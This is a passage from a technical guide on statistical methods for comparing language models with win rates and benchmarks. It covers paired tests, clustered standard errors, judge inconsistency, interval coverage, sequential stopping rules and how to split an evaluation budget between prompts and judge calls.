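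The three methods agree because 50 discordant prompts are enough, but they can diverge when there are few. If A wins all five discordant prompts out of 200, the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.06. The bootstrap gives about 0.01, because nearly every resample includes at least one of the five and none can include a prompt that B won. *Lost in the Request* switches to the exact test for this reason. Its comparisons had a median of 18 discordant items, and 20 of 114 had fewer than ten.

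### Why overlapping error bars settle little

Every paired test above finds a significant difference between the two policies, but a leaderboard that reported their win rates separately would obscure it. On the same 200 prompts, the 95% intervals are 49.6% to 63.4% for the ensemble policy and 41.6% to 55.4% for its rival. These overlap by almost 6 points, so many readers would conclude that the policies are indistinguishable. An unpaired test also finds no significant difference (p = 0.11), because it ignores the correlation of 0.51 between the verdicts on the two policies.

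If each win rate has standard error s, the two 95% intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 2 × 1.96s = 3.92s. An unpaired test requires a gap of 2.77s, because the standard errors of independent estimates add as squares. If the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, a paired test requires 1.96s, so it finds any gap between 1.96s and 3.92s significant even though the intervals overlap.

If two 95% intervals do not overlap, the difference is significant at the 5% level for any correlation, because the standard error of a difference can never exceed the sum of the two standard errors. This holds only for bars that show 95% intervals. Many papers draw bars that extend one standard error on each side of the estimate, and those can separate when the estimates differ by about 2s, which is not significant in an unpaired test.

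The unpaired formula is the right one when the developers published only averages or the two models answered different random subsets of prompts. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) uses it even though its models answered the same questions, and defends the wider intervals as cautious. They are cautious when the claim is that one model is better, but not when a wide interval leads a reader to conclude that a remedy did no harm.

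### Kotawala's required sample size

Analysts who plan a paired comparison often start from a calculator made for independent groups and then adjust the answer. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, shows how this can halve the sample by mistake. For two models with accuracies p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub> and correlation ρ between their scores, the correct number of shared questions is

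$$N^{*} = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\sigma_D^2}{(p_A-p_B)^2},\qquad \sigma_D^2 = p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)-2\rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}$$

This is the calculation above without the assumption that both rates are near 50%.

The shortcut measures the distance between two proportions with Cohen's h, defined as 2 arcsin √p<sub>A</sub> − 2 arcsin √p<sub>B</sub>. The arcsine stretches the scale so that the sampling noise is about the same for any proportion between 0 and 1. The analyst calculates the number of questions per model as (z<sub>α/2</sub> + z<sub>β</sub>)²/h², then multiplies it by 1 − ρ to account for the pairing.

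For two close models with accuracies around p and a difference of δ, h² is approximately δ²/(p(1 − p)). The shortcut therefore works out as

$$n_h \approx \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,(1-\rho)\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

In the correct formula, σ<sub>D</sub>² is approximately 2(1 − ρ)p(1 − p). The shortcut's result is too small by a factor of two because it includes the noise of only one of the two models being compared. Kotawala proves that the ratio of the shortcut's result to the correct one approaches one half quickly as the models get closer. At p = 50%, the ratio differs from one half by about δ²/3, which is less than 0.001 for a 5-point difference.

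In Kotawala's example, two models have accuracies of 65% and 60%, with a correlation of 0.3. The correct sample size is 1,028, but the shortcut gives 515. Kotawala reports that the formula in Cohen's 1988 textbook, G\*Power and R's pwr package all give 736 per model before the adjustment for correlation, while the Python library statsmodels gives 1,471. Two independent groups would need about 1,470 each. The figure of 736 is the answer to a one-sample problem, so a package's result may depend on which function the user calls. Evaluators can test any calculator by checking that it gives about 1,470 for this example before the adjustment. Kotawala does not claim to know how often published evaluations contain the error.

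### An audit of two leaderboards

Kotawala then audits public results by putting each observed gap into the correct formula and calling a pair unresolved if the benchmark has fewer than N\* questions. This standard is stricter than significance, because a pair is resolved only if its gap is at least 2.80 standard errors, which corresponds to p = 0.005. The running example, at 2.29 standard errors, is significant but unresolved, with about two thirds of the prompts it would need. As Kotawala acknowledges, the ratio of questions to N\* for a single pair adds no information beyond the p-value, just like power computed from an observed margin.

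Kotawala compared five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tests from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. Of the 40 comparisons, 11 were unresolved: all seven with gaps of up to 2 points and four of the ten with gaps between 2 and 5 points. The comparison closest to the significance threshold was a 0.46-point gap on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. The two models had 544 discordant questions out of 10,042, split 295 to 249. The approximate McNemar test gives p = 0.049 and the exact test gives p = 0.054, so whether the difference between the two models is significant at the 5% level depends on which test is used.

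Kotawala also took the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 12,032 questions, and compared each adjacent pair in the ranking. Four of the nine pairs were unresolved. Treating the test's 14 subjects as clusters raised that number to six.

All of these scores are accuracies on questions with known answers, and Kotawala leaves win rates to future work. The formula also applies to a common-reference design, where each model likewise gets a 0 or 1 on each prompt, but the correlations found in the audit may not carry over. Those range from 0.45 to 0.99, and the highest are between models from the same family.

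In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) used each of 22 models in turn as the reference on Arena-Hard-v2.0, a set of 750 prompts. Two models received different verdicts on only 45% to 61% of prompts, depending on the reference. The strongest model, OpenAI's o3, was the least useful reference because it beat all the others on about 500 prompts, so those prompts could not help to rank them.

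If the better of two models wins 55% of the discordant prompts, a one-sided sign test needs 617 discordant prompts for 80% power. Getting that many takes 1,012 total prompts with the most informative reference model and 1,372 with o3 as the reference, both more than the benchmark has. The two-sided test used elsewhere in these calculations would need about 1,290 and 1,740 total prompts, respectively. These totals are somewhat optimistic for plain win rates, because the judge used a five-point scale that treats a slight win and a clear win as different verdicts.

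### The clustered standard error

Pairing does not account for related prompts. Suppose a prompt set contains five requests for condolence letters, and the ensemble policy happens to be good at those. Its five wins are then weaker evidence than five wins on unrelated tasks.

The variance of an average is the sum of the covariances between all pairs of verdicts, including each verdict with itself, divided by n². With independent prompts, only the n variances remain, which gives the usual σ²/n. Now let the prompts form clusters of m, and let any two verdicts in the same cluster have correlation r. Each verdict then contributes its own variance σ² and m − 1 covariances of rσ², so

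$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat w) = \frac{1}{n^2}\,n\left[\sigma^2+(m-1)r\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(m-1)r\right]$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for household surveys. The standard error grows by a factor of its square root. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative.

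If the 805 prompts of the running example came in 161 clusters of five, with r = 0.2, the design effect would be 1.8 and the prompts would give the same precision as about 447 independent ones. The standard error would rise from 1.76 to 2.36 points. The 95% interval would run from 49.4% to 58.7%, and the p-value would rise from 0.022 to 0.09. Detecting a true win rate of 54% with 80% power would take about 2,200 prompts instead of 1,230.

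Writing more prompts on the same topics helps little, because with k clusters the effective sample size cannot exceed k/r, however many prompts each cluster contains. For 161 clusters and r = 0.2, that limit is 805, so no finite number of prompts on the team's 161 topics would match 805 unrelated ones.

The design effect is useful for planning. With the data in hand, the evaluator can skip r and calculate the clustered standard error directly, in a form equivalent to Miller's:

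$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(W_i-\hat w)\Big)^2}$$

The inner sum adds up one cluster's deviations from the overall mean. Unrelated deviations mostly cancel, but deviations in the same direction produce a large total, which adds a lot to the variance estimate when squared. The formula works for clusters of different sizes. A cluster bootstrap, which draws whole clusters with replacement, also accounts for correlation within clusters, and *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, includes one.

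Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last column below follows from the ratios.

| Benchmark | Questions | What forms a cluster | Clustered ÷ naive standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | Questions about one passage | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | One math problem in ten languages | 1.88 | about 710 |
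| RACE-H | 3,498 | Questions about one passage | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides much less information. Both benchmarks consist of questions about passages of text, so an evaluator can't guess the ratio of information to questions from a benchmark's format.

These ratios apply to one model's accuracy. In a comparison, the formula uses the differences D<sub>i</sub> instead of the scores, and the ratio can be quite different. A difficult passage lowers both models' scores on all its questions, which makes scores within the cluster similar but cancels out of the differences. Clustering therefore affects a comparison only to the extent that the gap between the models varies consistently from cluster to cluster. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, has 2,400 responses, 20 per prompt, with a correlation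 of 0.258 within prompts. For comparing groups of prompts, these are equivalent to 407 independent responses. The study notes that applying the same correction when comparing models that all answered the same prompts would move the error bars in the wrong direction.

### Clusters in win-rate data

**Repeated verdicts on one prompt** are the easiest cluster to overlook, because an evaluator who calls the judge ten times on each of 805 prompts may treat the 8,050 verdicts as independent. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by one model had correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 on one test set, so they carried only as much information about the item as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. Averaging the verdicts on each prompt first, then calculating the standard error from the 805 averages, accounts for this correlation.

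Paraphrases of one prompt also form a cluster, as do prompts written from one template. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that benchmark writers often produce prompts from a modest number of templates. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups a prompt, its paraphrases and all responses to them into one cluster, which reduced 670 units to 52 clusters in one measurement and 195 to 75 in another. Translations of one prompt, as in MGSM, also belong in one cluster. So do the turns of one conversation, because a poor first answer usually leads to a poor follow-up.

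Votes by the same annotator are also correlated, since someone who likes short answers tends to favor the terser model. If several annotators vote on the same prompts, votes are correlated both within annotators and within prompts. Counting pairs as before, the variance is the annotator-clustered variance plus the prompt-clustered variance, minus the ordinary variance, which both include. Models from the same training run form another kind of cluster, which matters for claims about a training method.

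Clustering doesn't always change the standard error much. When Lee clustered Chatbot Arena votes by prompt, the median ratio of clustered to ordinary standard errors was 1.000, because users rarely submit the same prompt twice. This check doesn't account for correlation between votes by the same user.

It can also be unclear whether a grouping should count as clusters. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues showed that this depends on how the data were sampled, and that correlation within groups does not by itself justify clustering. For example, Kotawala's clustering is right if MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects are a sample from a larger set of subjects. If the claim concerns a fixed mix of these 14, the correction is unnecessary and the number of unresolved pairs stays at four.

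The models in fourth and fifth place differ by 6.6 points, and 433 independent questions would be enough to resolve that difference. But the gap is concentrated in a few subjects, so the design effect is 31.5 and the number needed rises to 13,621. Kotawala treats the result as a sensitivity analysis, and other groupings left between five and nine pairs unresolved.

### When there are few clusters

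The clustered formula estimates a variance from one squared total per cluster, and with few clusters the estimate is noisy and tends to be too low. *GYROval* cites a guideline of about 50 clusters from the econometricians Cameron and Miller (a different Miller). *GYROval* also reports that tests with a nominal 5% threshold give false positives 8% to 12% of the time when there are 11 to 20 clusters.

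The best solution is to collect more clusters, even if each then has fewer prompts. If that is impossible, the evaluator can average the verdicts within each cluster and run a t-test on the averages, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one. This gives every cluster equal weight, and it raises the cut-off from 1.96 standard errors to 2.16 for 14 clusters and 2.78 for five. A sign-flip test needs fewer assumptions. If the models are equally good, each cluster's margin could as easily have had the opposite sign, so the evaluator computes the overall margin for every combination of signs and counts how many are at least as extreme as the real one. With five clusters there are only 32 combinations, so the p-value can't go below 0.06 even if one model is ahead in all five.

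AlpacaEval's 805 prompts come from five earlier prompt sets. No test on five sources can show that a model would also win on a sixth. The evaluator can still claim that the model wins on this mix, and can report the win rate for each source so that readers see whether one source produced the whole margin.

### Why a reference comparison may not predict the direct one

A model can have a higher win rate against a reference than another model and still lose to it head-to-head, even when the gap between their reference win rates is measured precisely. Suppose a perfectly consistent judge compares responses from A, B and the reference on 100 prompts. On 60 of them, B's response is slightly better than A's, but both beat the reference or both lose to it. On the other 40, A beats the reference and B loses to it. A's win rate against the reference is 40 points higher than B's, but B wins 60% of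 the prompts head-to-head.

Real judges also add inconsistency. A judge is transitive if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested this on AlpacaEval's prompts with 20 models. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, verdicts were intransitive on 4.0% of prompts for three models of clearly different strength and on 8.5% for three similar ones. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the share was above 20% for every trio. Most of these cases involve near-ties. When Xu and colleagues stopped treating close preferences as ties, GPT-4-Turbo's rates fell to between 0.25% and 2.9%.

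They found no cycles among whole models when the judge saw each pair in both orders. When the judge saw each pair only once, in random order, they found one cycle, in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. Milder discrepancies remained even with both orders. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, so a standard model of relative strength predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. A 4-point discrepancy on 805 prompts could be mostly noise, and a consistent judge can also produce one, as the example with A and B shows.

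Xu and colleagues ranked the models 20 times, using each model once as the reference, and only 20% of the models kept the same position in every ranking. Some of these changes must come from sampling noise among closely matched models, but a team that relies on a single reference is exposed to all of the variation, whatever its cause.

Newer judges still have this problem. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had 13 models compare sets of six answers to 650 questions. When all six answers came from the same model, even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of cases. Two policies trained from the same starting model are likely to produce similarly close pairs. People were also inconsistent on such questions. Choosing the judge with the fewest contradictions is not a reliable fix. In *Pair Difficulty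 Matters* (2026), larger models in a family generally contradicted themselves less, but the small Gemma-3-4B contradicted itself far more than GPT-5.4-nano and did not agree significantly less with human rankings.

Comparing each model with a common reference still recovers most of the order of a large leaderboard. In the Arena-Hard data, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found rank correlations (Kendall's τ) of 0.82 to 0.96 with the ranking from all direct comparisons, depending on the reference. They recommend comparing models directly when there are no more than three, since three models take three sets of judge calls either way. They also recommend it for comparing a new training method with the existing one it is meant to improve on, as the research team is doing. With two policies, a head-to-head comparison takes half as many judge calls as a common reference and directly measures the win rate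 the team wants to know.

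## Simulations: which intervals and tests keep their stated error rates

The formulas above assume that an evaluation has enough prompts for the normal approximation, enough clusters to estimate their variance, and a sample size that does not depend on the results. If one of these assumptions fails, a nominal 95% interval might contain the true win rate only 90% of the time, or 50%, and simulations can measure this shortfall.

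### How a coverage simulation works

To measure the coverage of a 95% interval, the evaluator picks a true win rate, say 54%, and simulates 805 random verdicts, each with a 54% chance of being a win. The evaluator then calculates the interval from those verdicts and checks whether it contains 54%. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain 54% over 10,000 repetitions. To measure a test's false-positive rate, the evaluator sets the true win rate to 50% and counts how often the test gives a statistically significant difference.

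The measured coverage has sampling error too. Near 95%, its standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05/R) for R repetitions, or 0.2 percentage points for 10,000. *evalci* checks its bootstrap intervals on 200 synthetic datasets, which gives a standard error of 1.5 points. With that many datasets, the check can detect a coverage of 85% but can't distinguish 93% from 95%. A simulation includes only the noise its author builds in. None of the coverage figures below includes variation between judges, so real coverage with a single judge can be lower.

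When head-to-head verdicts have no ties or clusters, an interval's coverage can be calculated exactly, without simulation. With n prompts there are n + 1 possible win counts, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of each. The coverage is the total probability of the counts whose interval contains the true win rate.

### Forty prompts and 26 wins

Suppose a policy wins 26 of 40 prompts, or 65%. Four common methods give these 95% intervals:

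| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 50.2% to 79.8% |
| Wilson | 49.5% to 77.9% |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 48.3% to 79.4% |
| Bayesian with a uniform prior | 49.4% to 77.9% |

Only the normal approximation excludes 50%. It takes its standard error from the observed win rate, which gives 7.5 points, but if the policies were equally good, the standard error would be 7.9 points. The Wilson interval removes this mismatch by testing every candidate win rate p with the standard error that p itself implies. It keeps each p for which |ŵ − p| is at most z√(p(1 − p)/n), with z = 1.96. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

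$$\frac{\hat w+\frac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\;\pm\;\frac{z}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat w(1-\hat w)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}$$

The exact interval uses binomial probabilities instead of a normal curve. It includes a win rate p if, at that rate, 26 or more wins and 26 or fewer wins would each have a probability above 2.5%. Equally good policies produce 26 or more wins 4.0% of the time, so the interval includes 50%. This method guarantees at least 95% coverage for every true win rate, but its interval is wider.

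The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, here the assumption that every win rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. Updating this prior with the 26 wins and 14 losses gives a Beta(27, 15) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

For two equally good policies, the binomial calculation gives this coverage:

| Prompts | Normal | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.1% | 97.9% | 97.9% |
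| 20 | 95.9% | 95.9% | 95.9% |
| 40 | 91.9% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| 100 | 94.3% | 94.3% | 96.5% |
| 805 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.2% |

When two policies are equally good, the normal interval at 40 prompts excludes a 50% win rate 8.1% of the time instead of 5%. Its error rate is closer to 5% at 20 prompts than at 40. Win counts are whole numbers, so coverage drops sharply when the interval for a likely count, such as 26 out of 40, just excludes 50%.

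### When the normal approximation is good enough

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using the normal approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies, on small benchmarks. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, and for each generated 200 datasets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Normal and bootstrap intervals fell well short of their nominal coverage on the small datasets. Even with 100 questions, 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to nominal coverage at every size, and exact intervals were wider than necessary.

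The 92.5% is an average over all true accuracies, including those near 0% and 100%, where the normal interval performs worst. A policy that wins 40 out of 40 gets a standard error of zero and a normal interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval is 91.2% to 100%. If the true win rate is 90%, normal intervals from 40 prompts cover it 91.4% of the time, and nearly all the misses come from policies that won 39 or 40. Comparisons with a very strong or very weak reference often produce win rates near 0% or 100%, unlike comparisons between similar policies.

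Miller recommends the normal approximation for evaluations with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept it for benchmarks with thousands. In their title, they describe it as a problem below "a few hundred" data points, but they decline to name a specific cut-off because it would depend too much on the context.

For win rates near 50%, the choice between normal and Wilson intervals has little practical effect above about 200 prompts. With 108 wins out of 200, their endpoints differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. For the running example, both methods give 50.6% to 57.5%. For win rates near 0% or 100%, the difference persists at larger sample sizes. A model that beats a strong reference on 16 of 805 prompts gets a normal interval of 1.0% to 3.0% and a Wilson interval of 1.2% to 3.2%.

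Bowyer and colleagues also point out that the better methods are no harder to use and no worse on large samples, which is a good reason to make the Wilson interval the default for plain wins and losses. The Wilson interval assumes that every score is 0 or 1, so an evaluator with ties should either drop them first or, on a large sample, use the standard error s/√n.

### Paired differences

In a common-reference design, an interval for the gap depends mainly on the discordant prompts, and there may be few of these even when there are many prompts. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* simulates this case with 15 to 100 items, using both synthetic data and random subsets of real benchmark results. For binary scores on synthetic data, three of its methods had the following average coverage:

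| Items | Percentile bootstrap | Bayesian paired (Bowyer and colleagues) | Bonett-Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 62.9% | 98.6% | 99.2% |
| 30 | 76.4% | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| 50 | 82.8% | 97.3% | 97.5% |
| 100 | 88.6% | 95.7% | 96.7% |

Most evaluators should expect better results from the bootstrap than these, because many of the synthetic scenarios are extreme, with one model winning almost every disagreement or with almost no failures. On the real benchmark results, its coverage was 83.0% with 15 items and 95.5% with 100. Still, the study strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items, and its results support that advice for binary scores.

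It recommends the Bonett-Price interval, which adds one imaginary prompt to each of the two discordant counts and then applies the usual paired formula. For the earlier example in which A wins all five discordant prompts out of 200, this gives an interval for the gap of −0.1 to 5.0 points. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not significant, which agrees with the exact McNemar test but not with the bootstrap. The Bayesian interval did about as well on average but did worse in its worst scenario (89.0% against 91.7%), and the study reports that its performance declines beyond about 125 items. This is probably because it relies on 10,000 random guesses at the true parameters, and fewer of them fit the data as the number of items grows.

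The same study measured false-positive rates for tests with a nominal 5% threshold. These are its results for paired binary scores on synthetic data:

| Test | Average false-positive rate | Highest in any scenario | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact McNemar | 1.0% | 5.3% | 28% |
| McNemar mid-p | 1.9% | 7.7% | 33% |
| Paired t-test | 2.8% | 8.3% | 37% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 2.9% | 11.0% | 37% |
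| Bayesian | 4.2% | 19.3% | 37% |

On small samples, the exact test is so conservative that it fails to detect differences the other tests detect. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split, which recovers some of the lost power. For the earlier example with 33 discordant prompts against 17, it lowers the p-value from 0.033 to 0.024. Small excesses over 5% in the third column may be sampling error, because each scenario had only 300 repetitions. A true rate of 5% then has a standard error of 1.3 points, so the highest of many scenarios would reach 7% or 8% even if the test's true error rate were exactly 5%. Sampling error cannot explain the Bayesian test's 19.3%.

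Paired t-tests did well on scores with more than two values, with average false-positive rates of 4.9% for continuous scores and 4.7% for five-point ratings. The bootstrap's rates were 6.6% and 5.7%. The study leaves win rates to future work, but its data types closely match those of common win-rate designs. Head-to-head verdicts without ties are a single binary sample, common-reference verdicts are paired binary scores, and a judge's probabilities are continuous. With half-credit ties, the differences can take five values, so the results for five-point ratings are the closest match.

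### Clustered data

Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions in groups, with a different success rate for each group. On small datasets, only a Bayesian interval that modeled the groups had the right coverage; intervals based on the ordinary or clustered standard error did not. The Bayesian interval had an advantage, though, because the simulation generated the data from the same kind of model that the interval assumes.

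Real data show how quickly coverage falls when the clusters are few. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used a small math model's answers to GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that creates many variants of each school math problem from a template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and checked whether the interval contained the model's score on the whole pool:

| Templates × variants | Actual standard deviation | Coverage, ordinary interval | Coverage, cluster bootstrap |
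|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval is about 13 to 14 points wide in every row, although the actual standard deviation more than triples. The cluster bootstrap helps, but ten templates are too few for it.

With even fewer clusters, correcting for clustering can make coverage worse. Qiu also drew sets of 40 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from 12 code repositories. When all 40 tasks came from one repository, the ordinary interval still had 83% coverage because tasks from the same repository were only weakly correlated. The cluster bootstrap had 0% coverage because every resample of a single cluster is identical, so the interval has no width.

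Qiu's remedy is to estimate the correlation from other data, such as a pilot or earlier results on the same benchmark. On GSM-Symbolic, a pilot on 15 other questions gave a correlation of 0.74 between variants of a template. For ten variants per template, that means multiplying the ordinary standard error by √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or 2.77. This raised coverage to 93–98% on the concentrated designs. All these figures are for one model's accuracy, and clustering often has less effect on a comparison between models.

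### Adding prompts until the result is significant

Even the best interval loses its coverage if the team decides when to stop by looking at the results. Suppose a team tests its two policies after 161 prompts, stops if p is below 0.05, and otherwise adds another 161, up to a maximum of 805. If the policies are equally good, each test has a 5% false-positive rate, but the team gets five chances. Five independent tests would produce at least one false positive 23% of the time. These tests share data, so the rate is lower, but it is still 14%. The normal approximation gives these rates for equally spaced tests:

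| Number of tests | Probability of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

With no limit on the number of tests, the team would be certain to get a significant result eventually, even if the true win rate were 50%, because the observed margin, measured in standard errors, keeps fluctuating while the threshold stays at 1.96. When the true rate is 50%, the 95% interval at the stopping point misses it as often as the tests produce a false positive, so with five tests the interval covers it 86% of the time. Stopping at a significant result also exaggerates the margin on average, as any selection for significance does.

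Teams often collect more prompts when a result looks promising, for example adding 400 after getting p = 0.08 on the first 400. If a team would have added them after any non-significant result, its false-positive rate is 8%. Adding prompts for a reason unrelated to the results, such as a larger budget, does not raise the rate.

### Planned interim looks

A team can still stop early if it fixes the number of tests in advance and makes each one stricter. For five tests and an overall false-positive rate of 5%, Pocock's method requires a margin of 2.41 standard errors at every test. The O'Brien-Fleming method requires 4.56 standard errors at the first test, then 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04.

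In the running example, if the analysis at 805 prompts had been the last of five planned looks, the observed margin of 2.29 standard errors would have been significant under O'Brien-Fleming but not under Pocock. The team therefore has to choose the method before it sees any results.

To detect a true win rate of 54% with 80% power, O'Brien-Fleming raises the maximum number of prompts only slightly, from about 1,230 to 1,260. The team would need only about 1,000 on average, because it would often stop early. Pocock's method raises the maximum to about 1,510.

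### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each prompt, with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true win rate. The team can therefore check the interval after every verdict and stop whenever it likes.

The guarantee comes from a fact about gambling. Someone who starts with $1 and plays only fair games, without borrowing, has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If two policies are equally good, betting on verdicts at even odds is fair, so reaching $20 is evidence against equality no matter when it happens. Repeating the argument with odds that would be fair at other win rates gives an interval of all the rates that the bets have not yet ruled out. One standard version, which also works for half-credit ties and probability scores, is

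$$\hat w_n \pm \frac{1}{2n}\sqrt{(n+r)\,\ln\frac{n+r}{0.05^2\,r}}$$

The team chooses r in advance, and the interval is most efficient at about 8r prompts. Even at that size, it extends 3.04 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96. With r = 100, the running example's interval would be 48.7% to 59.4%, so the team could not yet claim a difference.

Detecting a true 54% win rate with 80% power takes up to about 2,350 prompts this way, nearly twice the fixed design's 1,230, although at least half of such evaluations would stop by about 1,460. The team doesn't need to set a schedule of looks or a maximum number of prompts, and it can add prompts later if a reviewer asks for more. A team that can commit to five looks in advance gets most of the benefit from O'Brien-Fleming, with a much smaller increase in prompts over the fixed design.

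## Repeated sampling: how many responses and judge calls per prompt

The calculations so far use one response per policy and one verdict for each prompt. A team with a fixed prompt list, such as AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, can still reduce noise by sampling more responses to each prompt or calling the judge again on the same responses. How much this helps depends on how often the verdict changes between repeats.

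### The variance with repeats

Suppose an evaluator samples K response pairs for each of n prompts and calls the judge M times on each pair. Let q be the probability that the judge prefers the ensemble policy's response in a given pair. Three quantities then determine the noise:

- The prompt variance, s²<sub>prompt</sub>, measures how much the average q differs from prompt to prompt.
- The response variance, s²<sub>response</sub>, measures how much q differs between response pairs for the same prompt.
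- The judge variance, s²<sub>judge</sub>, is the average of q(1 − q), which is the variance of a single verdict on a fixed pair.

Averaging all the verdicts gives a win rate with variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat w)=\frac{s^2_{\text{prompt}}}{n}+\frac{s^2_{\text{response}}}{nK}+\frac{s^2_{\text{judge}}}{nKM}$$

Without ties, a single verdict is either a win or a loss, so the three components add up to about ¼ when the win rate is near 50%. With K = M = 1, the formula therefore gives the same standard error as before, 1/(2√n). A perfectly repeatable judge has zero judge variance, but it does not make this interval narrower, because the other two components then make up the whole ¼.

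If the judge accounts for 0.08 of a total per-prompt variance of 0.25, prompts and responses together account for the other 0.17. A second judge call on every pair lowers the total to 0.21, which cuts the variance of the estimated win rate by 16%. Doubling the number of prompts cuts it by 50%. Even unlimited judge calls would only lower the total to 0.17, making 805 prompts as informative as about 1,180 with one call each.

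New responses help more than new calls on old responses, because they average out the response variance as well. If the 0.17 consists of 0.07 for prompts and 0.10 for responses, the research team has these options:

| Design | Judge calls | Standard error | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 805 prompts, one pair, one call | 805 | 1.76 points | 4.9 points |
| The same, with a second call on each pair | 1,610 | 1.62 points | 4.5 points |
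| The same, with a second response pair | 1,610 | 1.41 points | 3.9 points |
| 1,610 prompts, one pair, one call | 1,610 | 1.25 points | 3.5 points |

With two responses from each policy, the team could also compare every response from one policy with every response from the other, which gives four pairs. The four verdicts share responses, so they form a cluster, and their average counts as one score for the prompt.

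### Estimating the components from disagreements

Two calls on the same pair disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), so the judge variance is half the disagreement rate. When the win rate is near 50%, a second call therefore reduces the variance of the estimated win rate by a fraction equal to the disagreement rate. For example, if the judge variance is 0.08, the calls disagree on 16% of pairs and a second call reduces the variance by 16%. Ayyagari's main judge disagreed with itself on about 5% of comparisons, so a second call to that judge would reduce the variance by only about 5%.

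To find the response variance, the evaluator samples a second pair of responses for each prompt and compares the verdicts on the two pairs. Half the rate at which the verdicts disagree is the response variance plus the judge variance. If they disagree on 36% of prompts, the sum is 0.18. Subtracting the judge variance of 0.08 leaves a response variance of 0.10. The total variance is ¼, so the remaining 0.07 is the prompt variance.

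With five verdicts per prompt, the average still contains a fifth of a single verdict's noise variance, so the variance of these averages across prompts overstates the prompt variance. Wang corrects for this by subtracting the remaining noise variance. In a test on math problems with five answers per question, estimates of the variance between questions were off by about 70% without this correction, even with 2,000 questions.

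Evaluators should also keep the result for every prompt. Some papers estimate noise by running the evaluation a few times and taking the standard deviation of the final scores, which discards most of the information. Wang shows that with 100 questions and five runs, this estimate has about 500 times the variance of one computed from the question-level results.

### Dividing a budget between prompts and judge calls

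Let a be the cost of one more prompt with its two responses, and b the cost of one judge call. With one response pair per prompt, a budget C pays for n = C/(a + bM) prompts. Writing S for the prompt and response variances together, the variance of the win rate is

$$\frac{(a+bM)\left(S+s^2_{\text{judge}}/M\right)}{C}=\frac{aS+b\,s^2_{\text{judge}}+bSM+a\,s^2_{\text{judge}}/M}{C}$$

Only the last two terms in the numerator depend on M. One grows with M and the other shrinks, and setting the derivative of their sum to zero gives the best number of calls:

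$$M^{*}=\sqrt{\frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{s^2_{\text{judge}}}{S}}$$

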